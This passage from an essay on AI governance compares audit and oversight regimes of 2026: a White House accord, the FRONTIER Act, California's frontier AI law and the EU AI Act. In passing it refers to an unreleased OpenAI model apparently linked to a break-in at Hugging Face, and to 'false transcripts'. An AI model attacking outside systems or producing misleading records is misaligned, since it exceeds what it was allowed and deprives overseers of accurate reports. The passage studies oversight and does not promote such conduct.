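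After the Hugging Face incident, METR also asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR would probably do some of this work itself, so Power might see an auditor using a failure to enlarge its role. The proposal is still sensible, because the investigation of this incident found things that a routine test of a finished model would have missed.

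### Who must act on an audit of an AI company

The American government also wanted auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company should have controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

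The accord is an unusually pure example of the control of control, with up to three groups checking the people who check the models. It at least names a committee that must act on a bad report, but that committee belongs to the company, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the public or a regulator. That was also the weakness at BCCI.

The accord has no legal force. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026),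 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

The proposed FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would create legal duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees. Like Fathom's scheme, the bill would have the government license independent verifiers, here for the largest developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and civil penalties would reach up to $1 million per violation per day.

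The bill is weaker on what happens between a worrying finding and a disaster. Fathom (2026), which supports it, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which leaves much room to dispute whether a risk qualifies while the company carries on. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, adds that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and verifiers are truly independent. OpenAI's false transcripts make the need for such records more urgent. OpenAI has endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

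California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators, but as enacted it does not require them to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. Developers write much of the standard they have to meet, as Facebook did with its privacy programme.

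Separate California privacy rules will require yearly cybersecurity audits at many companies that handle large amounts of personal data, starting with the biggest in 2028. The auditor may be an employee of the company. The audit report has to describe weaknesses and the company's plan to fix them, but the company routinely sends the state only a certificate that it has completed the audit. Power thought people were wrong to rely on the mere fact that an audit had taken place.

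The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the most power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice also asks for outside evaluators in most cases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

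| | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised, by an auditor the company hires | The company's own board committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July | Required for the largest developers | The developer, and the government at least when catastrophe is imminent |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Optional, but developers must describe it | The developer, and the attorney general if it breaks the law or its own framework |
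| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Expected under the code; the Commission can also appoint experts | The developer and the Commission |

Even the European powers might not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one.

None of these rules would have worked quickly enough on its own. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in. Even if an outside auditor had seen and understood the alert, a board committee might not have met in that time, and a regulator would have needed longer still to order anything. The people who could have stopped the attack were the OpenAI staff on call that day. An auditor could have helped more by visiting in the spring and staging a false alarm to test whether those staff knew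 when to stop an evaluation and whom to tell.
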